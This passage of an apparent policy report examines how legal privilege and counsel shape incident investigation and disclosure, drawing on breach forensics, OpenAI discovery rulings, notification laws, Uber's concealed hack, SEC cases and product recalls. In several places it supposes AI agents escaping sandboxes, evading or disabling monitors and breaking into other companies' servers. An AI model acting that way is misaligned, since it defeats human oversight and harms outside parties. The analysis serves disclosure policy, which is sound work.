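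The advice creates what Debevoise calls a Catch-22. A security firm that already knows the company's systems can respond faster, but its earlier work makes its report look routine. Debevoise suggests separate contracts with different scopes. The problem would be especially acute for a frontier AI developer, because very few outsiders know how its models and test environments work.

The engineers' track recommends fixes, but privilege doesn't protect it. Counsel who worry about both tracks may tell the engineers to write less, and the document most useful for safety would then lose the most detail.

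### Reports that nobody writes

Interviews with people who investigate breaches suggest that this happens often. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 expert interviews, held between 2020 and 2022, with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. The law review article by Schwarcz and colleagues reports more than sixty interviews and has three authors in common with *Lessons Lost*, so the two publications very probably rest on much of the same evidence.

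A company with cyber insurance usually calls a hotline after an attack, and a law firm typically answers and recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. By 2022, the law firm Mullen Coughlin was on the lists of 20 of the 24 insurers studied, and Clark Hill was on five. Investigators who want more work therefore have good reason to please a small number of lawyers. One investigator described spreadsheets that record how particular law firms, and even individual lawyers, like investigations to be presented.

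The second stage covered what those lawyers want. Their approaches varied, but most participants discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or putting recommended fixes in writing. When there was a report, some lawyers suggested edits that made the client look less culpable, for instance by obscuring the root cause. Reed Smith's guidance says separating legal from technical material does not allow counsel to "alter, omit, or suppress unfavorable findings", so at least some of the reported edits appear to go beyond what careful lawyers recommend.

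Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers also restricted direct contact between investigators and the client's staff, and insisted on using security firms that knew little about the client's network. The lawyers commonly refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. One investigator recalled reporting to a corporate lawyer who specialized in real estate and did not know the relevant security standards.

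These habits directly reduce safety. The US government's standard guide to handling computer incidents recommends that companies ask what could prevent a similar incident and share the answers. If the investigator explains the cause only in a phone call with counsel, an engineer who joins the company next year can't look it up, and neither can another company with the same flaw.

The interviews cannot show how large that cost is. Woods and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, referrals, an advertisement and cold e-mails, so their sample may not represent the industry. Investigators may resent being managed by lawyers, and lawyers may describe their practice as tidier than it is. Nobody checked whether companies that got written reports were hacked again less often than similar companies that did not get them. The researchers tested their early findings in an open online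 workshop and dropped one of the twelve after practitioners contradicted it. The lawyers indicated that they would not join such a workshop, so the researchers sent out a written summary of the findings about legal advice and collected comments by e-mail.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to AI developers. The companies in the study were mostly victims that wanted to restore their systems. A developer whose agent escaped must keep training and testing similar models, so it has a stronger reason to learn the cause. It also employs the people best able to find it. But it has more to fear from a written explanation, because it may be at fault.

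### The case for privilege

In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court defended privilege as a way to encourage "full and frank communication" between lawyers and clients. The government had argued that companies would consult lawyers anyway, because breaking the law is risky. The Court answered that companies might still investigate without privilege, but their investigations would be less thorough.

This is a serious argument for AI safety as well. An engineer who disabled a monitor to save time is more likely to tell counsel so if a plaintiff cannot read her answer. Counsel can then tell the executives that their draft statement is wrong. Without privilege, counsel might avoid asking, and the company might publish the false version in good faith. (The privilege belongs to the company, however, which can choose to reveal what she said.)

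Defenders of privilege can add that the same facts remain open to discovery. Discovery works well when a plaintiff knows what to ask, but less well if the engineer has forgotten, the facts are spread over thousands of agent runs, or the only person who understood the whole incident explained it aloud and moved on to another client. Privilege does not cause these problems, but access to a privileged report would often have solved them.

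The Supreme Court wrote that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all", because people can't rely on it when they decide whether to speak. Drawing on their interviews, Schwarcz and colleagues also blame much of the damage on uncertainty. A lawyer who can't predict whether a judge will protect a report has a reason to take every precaution, including the ones that keep engineers from learning anything. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that stressing confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of the work. They would protect incident investigations whether or not a lawyer runs them, and require companies to disclose the forensic evidence.

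### Testing AI models under privilege

Red teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, produces many records that a plaintiff could use as evidence of what the developer knew. Eichen and colleagues, writing before any court had ruled directly on whether privilege covers red teaming, suggest copying Target's use of two separate teams. One would test how well the model works, and the other, under outside counsel, would test for specific legal risks.

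They think the privilege claim is strongest when the test answers a legal question, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether a chatbot reproduces copyrighted text, and weaker when the test measures general performance. Testing whether an agent can break out of its sandbox seems closer to measuring general performance. Counsel might want the result to advise on computer misuse, but engineers need it before they can run the agent safely, and most courts would probably see that as the main purpose.

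Two rulings in copyright cases against OpenAI show that legal protection for prompts depends heavily on who writes them. In the first, authors' lawyers had prompted ChatGPT to summarise their clients' books, and OpenAI demanded all of their attempts, including the failures. Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) explains that the court refused in 2024 because it treated the prompts behind the unsuccessful attempts as the lawyers' opinions. The authors had to disclose only the prompts and outputs behind the results they used in their complaint. A developer's lawyers could try the same argument for tests they write themselves for a lawsuit.

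In October 2025, OpenAI tried to withhold a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs that its employees and counsel had produced while working on copyright compliance. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that it was a business document. According to Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, it had no confidentiality marking and no comments from in-house counsel. Two entries said that someone should contact counsel, but that was not enough to make the spreadsheet privileged.

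The same order covered internal messages about model safety and training, and the judge ordered OpenAI to produce most of what it had withheld. In some messages, employees were "contemplating not listening to legal advice" but did not say what the advice was, so the messages revealed nothing privileged. OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel for legal questions at its general counsel's direction. The judge assessed each message in it separately and protected only those that sought or gave legal advice. She also upheld several redactions elsewhere. Legal advice about a model's technical risks can therefore be privileged, but holding a technical discussion in a legal channel does not make it privileged.

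Privileged testing may do more harm by keeping results from the company's own staff than by keeping them from plaintiffs. Eichen and colleagues advise sharing the results only with staff who deal with the legal risks, and with as few of them as possible. But if the legal team finds that a model hides its actions from monitors, the people training the next model need to know. Counsel can share the results with them, but each additional recipient makes the testing look more like ordinary engineering, which privilege doesn't protect.

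### The deleted book datasets

OpenAI's longest public dispute over privilege began with a short factual explanation of why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. An employee downloaded the books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website that authors suing OpenAI call a "notorious shadow library". OpenAI made them into the datasets Books1 and Books2, used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. The reason matters to the authors because if OpenAI deleted the books believing it had broken the law, it would look like a wilful infringer, and wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work.

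Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, sets out how OpenAI's answer changed:

- In March 2024 its outside lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use", and they repeated this to the court in April.
- In January 2025 one of its in-house lawyers, Michael Trinh, testified on its behalf that lawyers had taken part in the decision. OpenAI's counsel then told him not to answer further questions about the deletion.
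- In May OpenAI told the court that it would not stop the authors from exploring non-use as a cause.
- In June it moved to withdraw both 2024 documents and replace them with versions that left out non-use.
- In July, after Trinh had testified again, its lawyers wrote that they did not believe any non-privileged reasons for the deletion existed.

Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion. She reasoned that OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons for the deletion that it called privileged, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed wilfully. After reading a sample of the communications, she wrote that they were "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

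District Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside in February 2026. He held that "non-use" was not legal advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged by stating it. He called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and its lawyers' instruction to Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts "improper", but he did not think either justified waiver. He also distinguished denying wilfulness from claiming good faith, and OpenAI had promised not to claim good faith. At a hearing in January he had been more critical of the changes, saying that "it's not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

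Stein's first point is the most useful for incident disclosure. If stating a plain reason for an action does not waive privilege over the legal advice behind it, a developer can say publicly why its agent escaped and still keep its lawyers' memos privileged. Counsel who oppose any explanation of the cause on waiver grounds would have a weak argument before Stein, but they could still object that the explanation is an admission. Other district judges do not have to follow the ruling, and it concerned a dataset rather than a safety incident.

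To keep its privilege, OpenAI gave up the chance to tell a jury that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful. An AI developer accused of knowingly letting agents into other companies' computers might find that defence much harder to give up.

The episode is also one of the few in which the public record, here Trinh's testimony, shows lawyers taking part in an AI company's decision. The author plaintiffs allege in their brief in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that OpenAI consulted its outside litigation counsel before deleting the books. OpenAI (2025) answered that it removed the datasets a year before anyone sued over its training on books, and that it had since recovered and produced them. The lawyers' advice remains unknown.

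OpenAI had withheld a whole Slack conversation about deleting the pirated books, but Judge Wang found that counsel's only contribution was to rename the channel. Jason Kwon changed it from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", according to a passage of the October order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025). A later reader would learn much less from the new name. Kwon's reason is not on record, and it could as easily have been a wish for a tidier project name as legal caution.

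### Transcripts, reasoning and evaluation logs

An AI developer may have a more detailed record of an incident than a factory accident investigator, who might find a broken valve and a few witnesses. The developer's record may include a transcript of every command the agent issued and every reply it received, along with evaluation logs showing the settings, prompts and scores of each test. It may also include the model's reasoning, which is text the model generated while working out what to do, and earlier product cases had nothing quite like it.

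None of this material fits the definition of legal advice. Software generates it automatically, usually before any lawyer has heard of the incident, and it would look the same if nobody ever sued. Sending a copy to counsel afterwards does not change why it was created. Reed Smith notes that work-product protection does not cover evidence taken from the scene of an accident, and an agent's transcript is similar evidence because it records the incident directly. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversation logs in the ordinary course of business, and it would be hard to argue that it keeps that many in order to consult its lawyers.

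The model's logged reasoning could be especially damaging. Suppose the agent's log includes a sentence about avoiding a monitor, written before the agent enters the other company's server. If an engineer had told counsel that she planned to avoid the monitor, a court might protect the conversation. But *Upjohn* covers what employees tell lawyers, and a model writing to a log is not an employee and is not talking to a lawyer. The plaintiff would have the text, though the developer could argue that it proves little because it is a poor guide to why the model acted as it did.

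Counsel's analysis of the logs has a better claim to protection than the logs themselves. A timeline with a lawyer's notes on which entries matter is typical opinion work product. Protection is less certain if counsel asks the engineers to rerun the model a thousand times to see how often it escapes. The 2024 ruling on the authors' prompts would support protection if the lawyers designed the runs for a lawsuit. But engineers would want to reproduce the failure anyway, so a plaintiff would argue that the developer would have run the same tests without the lawsuit.

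A plaintiff could therefore receive a vast number of transcripts with no guide to them, while the developer keeps the only readable account. The plaintiff would still be better off than if the logs were gone. Until a company has to impose a litigation hold, it largely decides how long to keep an agent's reasoning, unless another law requires the company to keep it. The book dispute suggests that courts may be slow to punish early deletion. The authors argued that OpenAI had destroyed evidence by deleting the datasets at a time of "substantial legal uncertainty", and that this should defeat its privilege. Both judges found that the authors had not shown enough to support that argument.

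## What have data-breach notification laws done to the timing and content of notices?

A company that keeps its investigators' report privileged may still have to notify the people whose data it lost. All 50 US states require such notice after a breach of personal data, and the European Union and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have their own rules. In principle, these laws prevent companies from staying silent. But counsel can still advise on the important questions of when the deadline started running and how to word the notice.

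### What starts each clock, and what stops it

For years California required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a standard that thirty other states roughly share, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*. A lawyer could defend many different dates under that wording. Since 1 January 2026, companies have had 30 calendar days from discovering a breach, or learning of it from someone else, to notify the Californians affected. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025) lists two permitted reasons for delay: the needs of law enforcement and the time necessary to determine the breach's scope. The second reason is broad, because a company that still doesn't know on day 30 whose records the intruder took can argue for waiting, and the breaches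 that take longest to investigate may well be the most serious.

California's breach-notification law has no harm threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, so counsel can't avoid notice by arguing that harm is unlikely.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell its privacy regulator about a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high, as Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* explains. Article 33 requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The EDPB, a board of Europe's privacy regulators, considers a company aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours keep running while the company gathers facts, but it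 can report in phases if it gives reasons for the delay.

Companies that report to the SEC must publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The filing is due within four business days after the company determines that the incident is material, and Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) adds that the company must make this determination "without unreasonable delay". The deadline applies even if the intruder is still inside the system. A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but Protiviti points out that asking for such a finding does not extend the deadline.

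The SEC did not specify what counts as determining that an incident is material, according to ITPro Today's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements*. It could be a board vote, a committee's minutes or a lawyer's e-mail. Materiality is a legal standard, so counsel very probably advises on it in most companies, and the start of the four days depends on that advice.

### One breach, two sets of deadlines

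Suppose a listed company has customers in California and France. On Monday 2 March 2026 an alert shows a strange login to a server that holds customer records. On Thursday 5 March engineers find that a large file left the server. On Monday 16 March an outside investigator confirms that the file held customers' names and identity numbers, and a big client threatens to leave. The client cancels on Thursday 26 March.

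A cautious lawyer would say that the company knew of the incident when its engineers reported their finding, and that the incident became material when the client threatened to cancel. A more aggressive lawyer would say that the company didn't know until the investigator confirmed the finding, and that the incident wasn't material until the client canceled.

| Rule | Cautious reading | Aggressive reading | Time gained |
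|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 72 hours to the regulator | Starts 5 March, due 8 March | Starts 16 March, due 19 March | 11 days |
| California, 30 days to residents | Starts 5 March, due 4 April | Starts 16 March, due 15 April | 11 days |
| SEC, four business days to investors | Starts 16 March, due 20 March | Starts 26 March, due 1 April | 12 days |

Under the GDPR, the lawyer's choice of starting date delays this notice by more than three times the 72-hour limit. Cutting the limit to 48 hours would speed up the notice by one day, while a clearer definition of "aware" could speed it up by eleven. California's limit is long enough that its length still affects the timing more than the starting date does.

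The aggressive reading is risky. A French regulator might well decide that a large file leaving a server full of customer records made the company reasonably certain of a breach on 5 March. An SEC lawyer could say that waiting ten days for a client's decision was unreasonable delay. But neither authority would learn the dates until later, and then largely from the company's own records.

Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, told the EDPB that employees in some companies deliberately delay informing senior managers of a breach because they mistakenly believe this keeps the 72-hour notification period from starting. This is one respondent's claim, made while arguing for a clearer rule.

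### What people actually receive

Notification rules also prescribe what notices must contain. California requires notices to use set headings, including "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved". An Item 1.05 filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact but should omit technical details that would hinder repairs, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. Maryland requires notices to list the types of information exposed and some contact details, but not the cause or dates of the breach.

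Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You ‘Might’ Be Affected*, randomly sampled 161 letters to consumers that companies had filed with Maryland's attorney general in the first half of 2018. They scored each letter's readability and coded its contents.

| What the letter contained | Share of letters |
|---|---|
| Types of information exposed | 94% |
| Cause of the breach | 93% |
| Date the company discovered the breach | 65% |
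| Date or period of the breach itself | 64% |
| Hedges such as "may" that obscured whether the reader was affected | 70% |
| A claim of no evidence that anyone had misused the data | 40% |
| A clear statement of what happened and which data it exposed | 14% |

Almost all the letters (97%) were difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median letter required a tenth-grade reading level, although literacy researchers recommend seventh to ninth grade for the general public. It was 1,575 words long and recommended eight protective steps. In 73% of cases, companies put one of the most effective steps, freezing one's credit file, in an appendix.

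Zou and colleagues conclude that companies include what the law requires more often than what it doesn't. That fits the results for dates but not for the cause of the breach, which 93% of letters gave even though Maryland didn't require it. California's template may explain this. Of the 106 Maryland letters with headings, 100 used California's, presumably because companies with customers in many states prefer to write a single letter for all of them. The headings don't guarantee informative text, though. Eleven letters gave the cause only as "unauthorized access", without explaining who got into what.

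The study can't show who wrote the hedges. Lawyers are the obvious candidates, since a company admits less by writing "may have included your name" than "included your name". But the hedges may also reflect real uncertainty. A company that sends one form letter to everyone whose details might have been in a stolen mailbox can't truthfully tell each of them that the thief has their bank number. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the missing discovery dates, because a company normally knows when it discovered a breach, and giving that date would reveal a slow notice.

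Older notification letters give more reason for suspicion. *An investigation of the impact of data breach severity* examined 512 breaches at 281 US firms between 2012 and 2015 and found that letters about more severe breaches tended to be longer, harder to read and contain fewer numbers. Complicated events take longer to explain, which could account for the length and difficulty. The lack of numbers is harder to justify, because companies usually have more to count after a worse breach.

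Even poorly written letters may do some good. Zou and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Sasha Romanosky and others that attributed a 6.1% drop in identity theft to the notification laws. They also cite a 2014 survey in which 32% of respondents said they had ignored a breach notice. Their own study did not test whether fewer people would ignore clearer letters.

### How Uber tried to define a breach away

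A company can try to avoid a notification deadline altogether by deciding that no breach occurred. Uber's attempt is unusually well documented because it led to a criminal trial at which one of the company's lawyers testified.

In 2014 an outsider copied the records of about 50,000 Uber drivers using a security key that an employee had accidentally published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Uber reported the breach, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began an investigation. In May 2015 the FTC ordered Uber to describe every breach since January 2014, including any new ones that occurred before it had fully complied with the order.

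Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified to the FTC on 4 November 2016. Ten days later a hacker e-mailed him. Uber admitted in its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California that, within about a day of the e-mail, his team knew intruders had copied some 600,000 drivers' licence numbers. In all, the stolen data covered about 57 million user records.

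Craig Clark, an in-house lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified under a grant of immunity, and Courthouse News' *Fired Uber attorney testifies against ex-security chief* reports his account. He said the licence numbers put the company in "reporting land". Sullivan asked how they could fit the hack into Uber's bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for finding security flaws, and Clark took this as both a request for legal advice and an order. Within a couple of hours he had a theory that if Uber treated the hackers as its own agents after the fact, it would have no breach to report.

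The hack and Uber's response were a poor fit for its published bounty policy, which described using a key to copy user data as "not cool" and allowed researchers to publicise a flaw once Uber had fixed it. Uber paid these hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement never to mention the hack. The agreement also falsely stated that they had taken no data.

The trial examined who had made that sentence false. Clark first testified that Sullivan had removed the crucial word. On cross-examination the next day, he conceded that he had removed it himself, though Sullivan had edited other parts, according to Courthouse News' *Former Uber general counsel testifies ex-security chief downplayed 2016 data breach*. Clark's testimony establishes that a lawyer drafted the document and supplied its legal theory, but it is much less reliable on who gave which instruction. The chief executive, Travis Kalanick,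 also knew. The Daily Journal's *FBI agent details communication between Uber executives over breach* (2022) reports that an FBI agent described e-mails in which Kalanick asked Sullivan to make sure the company could treat the matter as a bug bounty.

Other Uber lawyers were among the people deceived. In December 2016, the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC investigation sent Sullivan draft answers stating that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The hackers had just copied one that was not encrypted. Sullivan did not correct the draft, and Uber submitted it. The general counsel, Salle Yoo, testified that she learned of the breach only in September 2017, months after she approved a settlement with the FTC. Sullivan had also held the title of deputy general counsel since August 2016, so he was hiding the breach from colleagues in his own legal department.

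Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, brought in outside lawyers to investigate. Clark later admitted at trial that he had lied to them. On 21 November 2017, 372 days after the hacker's e-mail, Khosrowshahi announced the breach, and Uber fired Sullivan and Clark. The company later paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and the FTC replaced its draft settlement with a stricter one. Federal prosecutors agreed not to charge Uber and gave the new management's voluntary disclosure as one reason.

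A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and of misprision (concealing a known felony). He received three years' probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025. McKeown's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), amended that November, holds that permission to enter a computer must exist at the moment of entry, so the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court didn't need to decide this because Uber had such a duty and, in the judges' view, the jury must have found that he caused the company to breach it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026.

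A contract signed after an intrusion can't turn it into research, and an employee who arranges for the company to stay silent can commit a crime even if the legal duty to disclose is the company's. Sidley's *White Collar* (2022) advised clients to consider their notification duties after any bug bounty report. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, so it would not apply to a company that hides a breach nobody has asked about, although a misprision charge could.

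### The SEC's cases over minimising language

Uber said nothing for a year, but the SEC's cases of October 2024 concerned four companies that had published something. All four were customers of SolarWinds. Hackers had compromised its Orion software to reach the networks of organisations that used it. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point learned in 2020 that the hackers had got into their systems, and Mimecast learned in 2021, according to *Enforcement* (2024).

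| Company | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical | $4 million |
| Avaya | Wrote that the hackers had accessed a "limited number" of e-mail messages | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described its cyber risks in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Failed to disclose the extent of the attack | $990,000 |

The objections come from PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures* and the penalties from the National Law Review's *Four Companies Settle Allegations of Deceptive Cyber Disclosures with SEC* (2024). Unisys also faced a charge over its internal disclosure controls, which may help explain its larger penalty. The disclosures predated the four-day rule, so none of the cases involved it.

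McGuireWoods' *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024) quotes the SEC's position that each company had "negligently minimized" the incident. Counsel could no longer assume that the word "limited" was safe. Mimecast's case was in effect about a half-truth, which gives cautious counsel another reason to raise few subjects.

The companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* summarises their complaint that the agency was making rules through enforcement and relying on immaterial omissions. The settlements were also small for companies of this size, and a finance director might reasonably have preferred paying $1 million to litigating.

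The SEC had less success against SolarWinds, which contested the case in court. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer in 2023. In July 2024, three months before the four settlements, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds told investors after discovering the hack. He let a fraud claim proceed over a security statement that the company had posted on its website before the discovery. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025. A lawyer who reads all five cases would probably still strike out "limited" when the company knows the number, but would worry less about a first filing that turns out to be incomplete, and would closely check old marketing claims about security.

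### What carries over to AI incidents

Breach-notification laws apply only when personal data is compromised. California's statute covers businesses that own, license or maintain such data, and the GDPR covers breaches that destroy, alter or expose it. These laws don't require notice of an AI incident that leaves personal data intact and unexposed, however serious it is. Examples include an agent submitting a false tip to the police, a chatbot giving dangerous advice, or a model switching off its own monitoring during a test.

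Even when an agent does reach personal data, the duty to notify may fall on a company other than the one that knows what the agent was doing. If a developer's agent breaks into another firm's server and copies its customer list, the firm that owned the list must write to its customers. The developer, which has the logs, may not have to tell them anything under the breach statutes. Item 1.05 has a similar gap, because it may not cover an agent that attacks only outsiders. JD Supra quotes the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's systems. An attack launched from those systems seems to fit that wording, but the occurrence must also jeopardise the company's own systems or the information in them.

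Uber got around the notification laws by relabelling a theft as research, a tactic that carries over to AI more easily than the laws do. Such a label would be more plausible from AI developers because they run tests to provoke bad behaviour, so an engineer or lawyer could sincerely record a model's escape as a test result instead of an incident.

Prescribed contents seem worth borrowing for AI incident notices. Letters in a state that didn't require California's headings used them anyway, so a rule requiring developers to give the dates of an incident and its discovery would probably produce those dates. Deciding when a notification deadline starts would be harder. Uber's security team found driver's licence numbers in a stolen file, and by Clark's account almost everyone knew immediately what that meant. An engineer reading an agent's log may find nothing so definite, and two honest lawyers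 could disagree for weeks about whether the agent had escaped.

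## What do vehicle and product recalls show about lawyers and late disclosure?

American consumer-product law makes companies report possible dangers before they are sure. A company that makes, imports or sells household goods must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product could be seriously dangerous. Carmakers have a similar duty to a different agency. General Motors and its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise both failed to meet it, and the investigations that followed describe their lawyers' work in unusual detail.

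### A report that admits nothing

The consumer-product statute requires companies to report "immediately", which CPSC (2019) interprets as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, even if it never investigated.

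The regulations also specify whose knowledge counts. The agency treats a company as having the information once it reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance. It then allows at most five working days, in ordinary circumstances, for the information to reach the chief executive or whoever files the reports. If the periods run one after another, the company has 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 working days. Keeping a senior manager uninformed therefore gains the company at most the first five. Under the data-breach laws, by contrast, a lawyer can often argue that the company was not yet "aware".

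Counsel can still argue about whether a hazard is substantial, which depends on how many products the company sold and how likely and severe an injury would be. A knife isn't defective just because it can cut someone. But CPSC staff discourage long debates. The agency advises companies, "when in doubt, report", and says that many reports lead to no corrective action.

A company can report without admitting that its product is defective, and may specifically deny it. If it later agrees to a recall plan, the plan can state that it is not an admission. This removes one of a lawyer's best reasons for delay, but a full report can still help a plaintiff because it must give a chronology that starts with the first information the company received. It must also include complaints or a summary of them, and copies or drafts of the letters and press releases meant for customers.

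CPSC generally can't publish what a company reports unless the agency has filed a legal complaint, reached a settlement, published a health or safety finding, or obtained the company's consent. Even then, the *Consumer Product Safety Act* normally requires 15 days' notice before the agency releases information that identifies a manufacturer. The manufacturer can comment, and can sue to block the release if it thinks the agency has not taken reasonable steps to make the information accurate and fair. The agency can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires less notice.

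Confidentiality probably leads companies to file some reports they would otherwise postpone. But it also means the owner of a dangerous product may learn of the danger weeks after the regulator does, and it lets the company's lawyers argue over the regulator's announcement as well as the company's own.

Lawsuits count as safety information under the CPSC's rules. A company has to consider injury claims when it decides whether to report, and manufacturers must separately report certain suits that they have settled or a court has decided. A legal department therefore can't treat its claims files as purely legal records. Cars fall outside these rules, but claims files also mattered a great deal at General Motors.

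### Peloton's two years

Peloton began selling its Tread+ treadmill in September 2018. By December it was receiving reports that the machine had pulled people, pets or objects under its rear. According to the settlement notice, CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), Peloton started moving a warning label to the rear of the machine and studied whether it could add a guard there, but it did not report to the agency.

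On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that one of its treadmills had killed a six-year-old child. It reported the death to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission the next day. By then it had more than 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including 13 injuries. Its report to the agency left out contact details for some consumers, and the agency had to issue a subpoena to get them. On 17 April, 44 days after the report, the agency warned the public on its own because Peloton had not agreed to a recall. Consumer Reports says that Peloton resisted a recall even after the warning. Peloton and the agency announced a joint recall on 5 May.

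Peloton agreed to pay $19,065,000, of which $16,025,000 was for reporting late. The rest was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The company admitted no violation and pointed out that it had a compliance programme and had itself told the agency about the 38 machines.

The label and the guard were attempts to make the treadmill safer, and the evidence rule on later fixes would often keep a jury from hearing about such steps when deciding fault. But the CPSC listed both in its charges, apparently to show how much Peloton understood in 2019. Counsel who hears that an engineer has proposed a guard should therefore treat the proposal as a reason to report.

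Peloton sold about 125,000 of the treadmills for more than $4,000 each, so the penalty for reporting late comes to about $128 per machine. That is a weak deterrent if reporting early would have stopped sales. The agency still brings these cases, and in August 2026 it announced a $16.875 million settlement over another treadmill (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026).

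The Peloton settlement doesn't describe any lawyer's advice. Counsel may have argued in 2019 that the reports did not yet show a substantial hazard, or an engineer may have thought the new label would solve the problem and never called counsel.

### What General Motors' lawyers saw

In the early 2000s, a single engineer at General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that was far below the company's specification. GM used it in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch turned so easily that in 2004 a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). When the key slipped out of the "run" position, the car lost its power steering and power brakes, and its airbags would not inflate in a crash.

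GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. The next month it asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why. That July, Valukas (2014) summarised his findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*. He testified that engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue, because they did not understand that the airbags would fail too. They argued in committees about whether any fix was worth its cost. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. For years afterwards, investigators could not explain why accident data differed so much between older and newer Cobalts.

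GM's lawyers learned of the problem through individual crashes. They began to see claims in early 2006, according to *A Failure to Start*, an article about the Valukas report's criticisms in ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers. One group of GM lawyers worked on safety and another on product liability suits. Members of both groups sat on the committees that decided whether to settle, and engineers helped them assess the claims. These lawyers were therefore among the few people at GM who regularly read about Cobalts crashing without their airbags opening.

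MPR News reports that in 2007 GM had a state trooper's report in its files linking the ignition switch to the airbags. By 2011, Valukas testified, GM staff knew that there was a pattern and that the switch might be to blame. That year, the company's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, for leaving the problem unresolved for so long. Lawyers who give such a warning are predicting what a jury might do, but their prediction rests on a judgement that the company has known of a danger and done too little. Someone in the legal department needed to pass on that judgement to the people who could order a recall.

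Arnold & Porter (2015) describes a six-month period in which GM's in-house lawyers kept settling lawsuits without input from the company's engineers or safety inspectors. One junior lawyer asked about a recall and was told that the engineers were already working on it. According to the Valukas report, quoted in ACC Docket, this lawyer came away with the "vibe" that the legal department had done all it could.

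### Why the warnings stopped below the top

GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, said that he did not learn of the switch problem until early 2014. This was partly because GM's staff lawyers could settle a case for less than $5 million without going to him, so the department could handle a run of fatal crashes as ordinary settlements. The threshold was based on how much a case would cost, which is a poor guide to whether other drivers are in danger.

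The company's committees made this worse. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, cites chief executive Mary Barra's description of the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody carries it out. A lawyer who had told the right committee could feel that they had done their duty. GM and one of its main suppliers also went through bankruptcy in these years, and a junior lawyer might well have hesitated to bring senior colleagues what looked like a routine defect.

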